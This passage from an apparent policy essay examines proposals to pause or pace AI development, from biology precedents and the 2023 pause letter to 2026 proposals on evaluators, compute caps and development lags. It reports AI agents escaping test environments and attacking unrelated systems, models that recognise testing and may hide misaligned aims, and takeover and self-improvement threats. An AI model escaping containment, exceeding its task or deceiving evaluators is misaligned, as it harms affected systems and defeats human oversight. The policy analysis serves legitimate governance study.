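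In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of accidents, including shipments of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. That October the government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Officials could exempt urgent research. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, found that the main funding agency had sent letters about 18 grants or contracts. The agency had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013.

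Even this narrow pause stopped work it should not have. A flu researcher told a government committee that her stop order covered surveillance of viruses already circulating (WGBH, *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding*, 2014).

The government hoped to agree on a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. Its advisers held two symposia and commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. The policy of December 2017 set eight criteria for funding, including that the benefits had to justify the risks, that no safer experiment could answer the same question equally well, and that the altered virus had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Without the last condition, scientists might create a disease to learn how to fight it, even if it would never have existed otherwise.

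Over the next seven years, officials reviewed only four proposals under these criteria. They approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein finds the small number hard to reconcile with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research. The policy also didn't cover privately funded work.

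The argument continued after the policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which followed in July, prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous experiments.

### Why biologists could stop

Both pauses affected a few laboratories that depended on public money. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA projects, so a scientist who ignored its rules risked losing a grant. Researchers could also continue nearly all their other work during both pauses.

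Commercial rivalry was also weak, though not absent. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that company representatives attended Asilomar, and that researchers already hoped to make insulin with engineered bacteria. But few useful products arrived before the mid-1980s. In 2004, Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest often complicated them.

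In 2023 only a few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause didn't require many laboratories to agree. But those companies were competing for the same customers, and a pause would have stopped the central project of each business. They also relied on private investors, so no public funder could threaten to withdraw their money.

### Would careful developers have lost ground?

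Three months before the letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people worried about AI were too quick to dismiss slowing it down. She pointed out that they would spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but thought it unrealistic to ask people not to build a dangerous one. She listed valuable technologies that society had held back, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, which shows that restraint is possible but can be a terrible mistake.

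The usual reply was that the developers who cared most about safety would be the most likely to stop, and the others would overtake them. Grace answered with a simple game. Two rivals each decide whether to build advanced AI, and each side that builds it loses one unit. If either builds it, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units. If only one builds it and there is no disaster, that side takes ten units from the other. The table gives one side's average result.

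| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

If p is the probability of disaster, building alone yields 9 − 20p, which is better than nothing only if p is below 45 percent. If the rival is building, joining in yields −1 − 10p instead of −10, which is better if p is below 90 percent. Between those limits, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. A pause can then hold if each side knows that the other has stopped, because neither gains by breaking it.

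Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. One seems to favour racing too much, because it makes a disaster no worse than losing to a rival. If a disaster meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the lower limit would fall from 45 to about 8 percent, which is within the 5 to 10 percent range that Grace gives for the median AI researcher's estimate of extinction risk.

The game supports the signatories' demand for a verifiable pause that included everyone and also explains why the companies ignored it. The letter gave no method for checking that a rival had stopped. A developer that expected others to continue had good reason to continue too, even if it would have preferred that everyone stop.

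Another problem was that the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies trailing OpenAI could have used the six months to reach GPT-4's level without breaking the pause. OpenAI would have lost part of its lead, and the race might have been closer when it resumed.

### Overhang

Critics also raised the danger of overhang, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could backfire. A pause on training large models doesn't stop engineers from designing better chips, companies from buying them or researchers from finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these advances in the next model, so capabilities might rise in one large jump instead of several small steps. Researchers would then have less chance to find faults in moderately capable systems before much more capable ones arrived.

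Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, estimated the effect of hardware alone. The computing power a given sum buys had doubled every 2.5 years, so it would be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause. At the same rate, it would grow by only about 15 percent in six months. More spending and better methods would add to this. If effective computing power grew ninefold in a year, as in the earlier illustration of Anthropic's research threshold, a six-month pause would leave an overhang of about threefold.

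Even a threefold jump would normally let developers recover no more than the time they lost to the pause. The main danger is the size of the jump, which governments could reduce by letting developers increase the compute for each new model gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this, and noted that the amount of compute companies could legally use would still grow faster than usual during a gradual return.

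Overhang is therefore a much better argument against a ten-year pause than against a six-month one. The short pause had a different weakness. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's account of a debate held later in 2023, reports that most participants expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model anyway. If so, the pause would have stopped very little and therefore created little overhang.

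The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Some preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted to pause until a regulator was ready, however long that took.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Belrose's main objection was that a pause would harm alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers improve a system by watching it misbehave, changing something and testing it again, and a pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose saw the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. With no general-purpose system to study, researchers had worked mostly on theory, much of which proved to be of little use for the models companies later built.

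Other participants thought this was too harsh on the theorists, some of whose ideas had lasted. A simpler reply to Belrose's objection is that GPT-4 was new in March 2023, so researchers could have studied it for six months without running out of questions. After ten years, the objection would be very strong.

Belrose also thought that GPT-4 was already so well aligned that it was hard to imagine much improvement. Critics answered that a model might behave well under supervision while having different aims that its training wouldn't reveal. Frontier models now often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers could hardly have studied in models too weak to do it. This supports Belrose's claim about needing newer models, but it also makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment than Belrose assumed.

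### The harms that already existed

Some critics thought the signatories were worried about the wrong things. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose paper on the dangers of large language models was cited in the letter's first footnote, responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the use of artists' work without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and immigrants under automated surveillance, to have a say.

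They were right that a pause would do almost nothing for these people. It would leave every existing system in use, and a company could stop training larger models and still exploit the workers who filter its current model's output. The pause addressed only the dangers of future systems, although the signatories did mention propaganda and job losses. Gebru and colleagues supported some of the signatories' proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media.

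This is an argument against a pause only if calling for one took political attention away from other laws. It may have done so to some extent, since legislators have limited time. But dismissing the larger dangers as imaginary looks much less reasonable now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its framework. Rules on disclosure and liability would have helped with both kinds of harm, and governments could have passed them without a pause.

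### What six months could have bought

The six months would have ended in September 2023. No pause took place, but Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that month, and OpenAI published its framework in December. Companies could therefore write voluntary safety rules in roughly the time the signatories asked for, though a pause might have pushed them to agree on one shared set.

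The rest of the programme was far too ambitious for six months. Biologists took two years to turn a call for a moratorium into official rules for one kind of experiment, and the virus policy took more than three. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027. The scientific goal was even further away. Even in 2026 Anthropic couldn't satisfy METR that its models weren't misaligned, so six months of work in 2023 would hardly have made much more powerful systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. After six months, companies would have had to either resume without meeting the signatories' standard or extend the pause with no clear end.

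The economic cost would have been low, however. Given Jones's value of life and an eventual increase of one percentage point in economic growth from AI, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by about 0.08 percentage points. This estimate leaves out any lives that earlier medical progress would have saved. It also assumes that developers would not catch up afterwards. If they did, both the cost and the benefit would be smaller.

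Dario Amodei, who came to favour slower development, still thought in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023. He was probably right that it made little sense as a way to make the next models safer. A better argument for it is that companies would have had to define a limit on training and let outsiders check that they were keeping to it, at a time when a mistake would have done little harm. Anthropic now says it wants the option to pause if rivals verifiably do the same, and practice from 2023 would have made that easier to arrange. But a pause without inspections would not have given companies that practice, and might have convinced people that pauses were pointless.

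## The 2026 move to slow the leading companies

In 2023 the leading AI companies carried on training despite the request for a six-month pause. Three and a half years later, several of their chief executives were asking for a slowdown, though not a pause, and they wanted their rivals to slow down too.

### What changed between June and September

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The following month, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people signed. The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow the whole frontier. They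 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for senior people to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Others were more cautious, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on July 28 (akrolsmir, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

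Incidents over the summer made the matter more urgent. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal testing environments, and that some had hacked into real systems. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. On August 18, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

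In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards. A resignation is weak evidence about the danger, but it made the subject harder for the companies to avoid. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals.

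Amodei published his essay the next day. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it within hours, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Jensen Huang disagreed. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

### Amodei's case for more time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. He writes that this recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry and could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

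There is good evidence that progress has sped up. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) cite the companies' own figures that AI now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, and that the work agents do for each OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold in five months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

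The size of the acceleration is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. Using a different measure, METR estimated a doubling for Anthropic rather than a sevenfold increase. People still lead most of Anthropic's research, so AI isn't yet improving itself without them. Amodei's claim is reasonable if it means that AI is speeding up AI research, and that is enough to support his argument for acting before this research no longer needs people.

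Amodei's other reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and its dates could easily be wrong. But the incident suggests that the damage was small because the agents weren't capable of more, not because they respected the limits of their task. METR gave a similar reason for judging the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

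Amodei argues that a slowdown would help alignment research more now than it would have in 2023. He writes that slowing down to study alignment then would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Current models can do both, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and test ways to prevent it. He believes that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants AI to be used.

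Amodei doesn't say how much a delay would reduce the risk, and his own assumptions imply that it would also do harm. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. By Bostrom's rule of thumb, a two-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.6 percentage points. If the risk is around 10 percent, removing a sixth of it would be enough. It seems plausible that two years of work on models that researchers can study would achieve this, but nobody has shown that alignment research would.

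### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations such as METR who would have much the same access as a company's employees. They would check that the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would also let rivals check that a company had slowed down, which the 2023 proposal gave them no way to do.

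In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. The steps needn't happen in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

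| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both release and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's for outside evaluators at each company |
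| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that a company may not pass without matching gains in safety and security |

The law would set a minimum standard, and states could set stricter rules in most areas. Companies that obeyed it could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness.

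The speed limit is the newest idea. It would keep a new model from immediately improving its successor, so people would have time to study the new model first. Parekh believes no other head of a frontier company had proposed one. In *Today's AI safety posts*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) thinks even a short wait would help prevent a runaway loop, because AI could still be used to build models but wouldn't speed up the work without review.

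Amodei also considered two broader ways to slow development, according to CyberScoop. A government could limit the compute that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training and deploying new models until they had suitable safeguards. He is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A limit on compute would slow all developers, however careful they were. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a company had to stop.

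This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement in the same essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He apparently means that governments should be able to stop a developer whose safety work has fallen behind, but shouldn't stop the whole industry for a fixed time. If every developer had fallen behind, however, the rule would produce the general pause he rejects. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. The five principles answer only part of that complaint, because they don't define the threshold for "matching gains in safety".

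### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture the access it promised to embedded evaluators. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable, though researchers may still use it for safety and security. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January.

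In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the postponement was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. No particular security incident prompted it. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Parekh adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow.

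Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is much less demanding, at less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. He acknowledges that it prevents only the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. But Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also drop them. The company has already withdrawn its earlier promise to pause, which is a good reason to prefer a law.

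OpenAI has slowed its training too, although accounts of the timing differ. Heath reported the pause in August. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

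OpenAI has also published data that it had kept private for years on how 13 of its models performed after the first stage of training. The data give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands and, as the analysis by Cotra and colleagues shows, make claims about the speed of progress easier to check.

### How fast AI improves, or how capable it becomes

The two companies disagree about what should trigger a slowdown. Anthropic is mainly worried that capabilities will advance faster than safety work, so its proposals would let development continue as long as safety kept up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques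 improved and people's abilities grew.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing such limits partly on a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as loss. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely fragments.

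Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. Pachocki suggests combining perplexity with other measurements, and acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

On December 4, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why a limit based on loss would be incomplete. Each company tests its models on different code, so a loss of 0.8 at one may not mean the same as 0.8 at another. Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. Kaplan warns that companies unable to improve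 pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

This is a serious objection to using loss alone, which Pachocki hadn't proposed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that even a simple limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other pacing proposals. Its advantage is that a company can't easily dispute whether it has passed the limit. Anthropic's approach covers more of what makes a model dangerous, but it requires somebody to judge whether safety has kept up. The dispute over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed shows how much people can disagree about such judgements.

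The two approaches are compatible. Delaying the use of new models to build other models would slow progress toward dangerous capabilities, and a ceiling would stop developers from passing a certain point before they were ready. Neither would work well if each company checked only itself. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's statement names no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply includes embedded evaluators.

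### The White House's position

The US government has been less willing to slow down. *Winning the Race*, the White House's July 2025 AI action plan, said that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On this view, a slowdown gives up those benefits and may hand them to China. Parekh reports that after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's first essay, Washington called the alarm a hoax.

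Later in September the administration and the companies reached a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman says the companies agreed to set safety standards and best practices for their systems, and Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord could therefore spread good practices without reducing the United States' lead, but a company could ignore it with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

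Amodei accepts much of the argument about China. He writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. By his own account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Gaining the one or two years he hopes for could use up that entire lead unless China also slowed down, either by agreement or because it lacked chips.

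The argument for pressing ahead is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but much weaker against a six-week delay or inspections that needn't delay anything. It also depends on whether the country that builds the most advanced AI can control it. If the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is a guide to how more capable systems might behave, building them first could be dangerous for that country too.

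The politics of AI regulation may be changing. CyberScoop describes the November midterm elections as partly defined by a backlash against AI and data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, and his party has since won one. A bill would still need to pass the Senate, and the president could veto it.

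### Can competitors agree to slow down?

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, because their customers may then pay more or get worse products. On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

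The lawsuit may fail, because public support for the same idea isn't obviously an agreement to act on it, and a company can decide on its own to slow down even if it hopes others will follow. But the subscribers would have a stronger argument if each company promised to slow down only if the others did, with inspectors to check. That arrangement would do much more to end a race than separate gestures would, but it would also look far more like the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids.

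Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can share methods for testing models without agreeing on how many to release. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

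Their caution is sensible because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop new models might also discuss prices, and an exemption written for safety could protect both conversations. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress instead of making a deal with each other. Amodei's November proposals have this advantage over the industry agreement he suggested in September.

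### Who pays the evaluators?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that support, he expects the companies to capture the evaluators. He argues that an evaluator who has the same skills as the Anthropic employees alongside them, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for a job there. If the company pays the evaluator a similar salary, the evaluator depends on the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

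He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which gives some reason for optimism, but Anthropic also redacted key evidence from one of METR's own reports. An evaluator working inside the company can see more, but still can't force it to publish or to stop.

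Karpf wrote in September, when Amodei's commitment to evaluators was voluntary. The November proposals would require evaluators by law and give licensed testers the power to block a model, which answers Karpf's objection about authority but doesn't solve the problem of pay. Congress could charge the companies a fee that a regulator would use to pay the evaluators, much as the federal regulator of national banks pays its examiners. It could also make evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected.

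### Self-serving, or too weak?

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way. When Anthropic announced its voluntary measures on November 30, its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading.

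People have been suspicious of OpenAI as well. When Altman raised the idea of a slowdown in September, the company was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui. A cynic could say OpenAI had less to lose from pausing training then. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of progress while running one of the companies responsible for it.

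That is less hypocritical than it seems, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down without being willing to do so alone. A proposal's effects also matter more than the motives behind it. A rule that froze every company at its current level would favour Anthropic by preserving its lead. Requiring companies to wait before using their newest models for research would disadvantage Anthropic, because it would have to set aside the most capable model while its rivals could catch up. This speed limit is therefore the hardest of the five principles to explain as self-interest, provided that the law makes the wait long enough to matter.

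Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports much of the proposed law, including its protection of state rules and of people's right to sue, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety. If its example encourages rivals to speed up while they copy standards that are too low, the world may end up less safe.

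Amodei argues that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but admits that the race to the top still partly works for a company that doesn't. The history of company safety frameworks supports Mowshowitz, since rivals followed Anthropic's first policy while OpenAI's GPT-4 was still ahead of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could probably give up some of its lead, for example by extending its 14-day wait to the 60 days it wants the law to require, and still persuade other companies to follow its safety practices.

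## Rules for slowing down: what they cost and how much risk they remove

By September 2026 several chief executives wanted slower AI development, but they hadn't agreed on a rule for achieving it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post from that June, had argued that people debated at length whether to slow down but hardly discussed how. Since then researchers have proposed specific rules, and an economist has tried to calculate what such rules would cost and how much risk they would remove.

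### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers the US government four options. The group, which forecasts AI progress, suggests starting with the simplest and moving to better ones as the government learns to enforce them.

| Option | Example | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
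| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research | How much compute each kind of work uses, and that the company publishes its safety research |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Which model does each job, and whether the job counts as AI research |
| Cap on monthly risk | Each company may run at most a 1 percent existential risk per month | The risk itself, which outside assessors would estimate |

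A pause is the easiest rule to check, because any training breaks it. The project treats it as a stopgap. During a pause, a company could still stockpile training data for later, and engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish this work from safety research, since much research is both. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from their safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost, and its rivals would benefit. But companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant.

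A nine-month lag is much longer than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. It would delay the point at which a model could sabotage its successor's training, and the public would probably get each model before its maker could use it for research. People who doubt that AI will speed up research have little reason to object, because they would expect an older model to be almost as useful.

The project thinks a risk cap would be best if it worked, because it would reward anything that made AI safer. For example, a company that caught a model trying to shape its successor's aims could withdraw that model instead of merely slowing down. But companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The example cap is also very high compared with US aviation rules, which, as the project points out,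 allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Accounting for compute

In November, two of the project's researchers, Larsen and Dean (2026), developed the idea of compute shares further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that companies log and classify every job their chips run and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. A cap on capabilities research would follow. Their illustration shows how a company's compute might shift.

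| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66 percent | 20 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Filters against misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Other research, including safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

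Rules that aren't about compute may need the same accounts of compute use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of a ban on using the newest model for research. An auditor who doesn't know what all of a company's chips are doing can't rule out that some are being used to break the ban. Lifland also warns that delaying only training runs creates an overhang, because better methods build up during the delay and can be used when training resumes. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is open to this objection, although not much can build up in that time.

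The accounts won't be exact. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) judge that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a 15 percent cap could cheat by using 21 percent. Assuming that research speed rises with the square root of compute, the company would work 18 percent faster than the rule allowed, which would weaken the cap but not make it pointless.

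*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), rates caps as similar to lags or slightly better. It concludes that combining the two would be ideal, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later. The choice depends partly on why research has sped up. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI also has reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. If that is right, limiting research compute would achieve more than METR's figure suggests.

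A bill introduced in California on December 8 would impose both. It would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

### Slowing down only if a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes innovation, wouldn't slow anything yet. It recommends that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. This rule has the same if-then form as the companies' own safety frameworks. Progress under it might still be much faster than today's.

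IFP also proposes five criteria for anything the government does now. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more careful companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse

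An immediate pause meets the second criterion well because it frees compute for customers, but it fails the third because it gives up progress whether or not the danger is real. A risk cap might fail the fifth criterion. Verified accounts of compute do best because they don't slow development and would help enforce almost any later rule.

However, the criteria account for the losses a measure would cause if the danger turned out to be small, but not the losses a weak measure would allow if it turned out to be large. A policy could meet all five and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. IFP relies on the thresholds to deal with this, but admits that the risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

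### The danger of having a model and the danger of improving it

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model for comparing these rules. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. During this period, a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

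Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' wishes. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows how a newly trained model will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly hazard = (h + k × v) × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard, v is the capability gained per month and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each 0.69 added to S halves the danger.

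Slowing down does not by itself change the total step hazard, as in the earlier example of ten risky releases, but it adds state hazard because the laboratory spends longer with each model. It therefore reduces danger only if people learn enough in the extra time to more than offset the added hazard.

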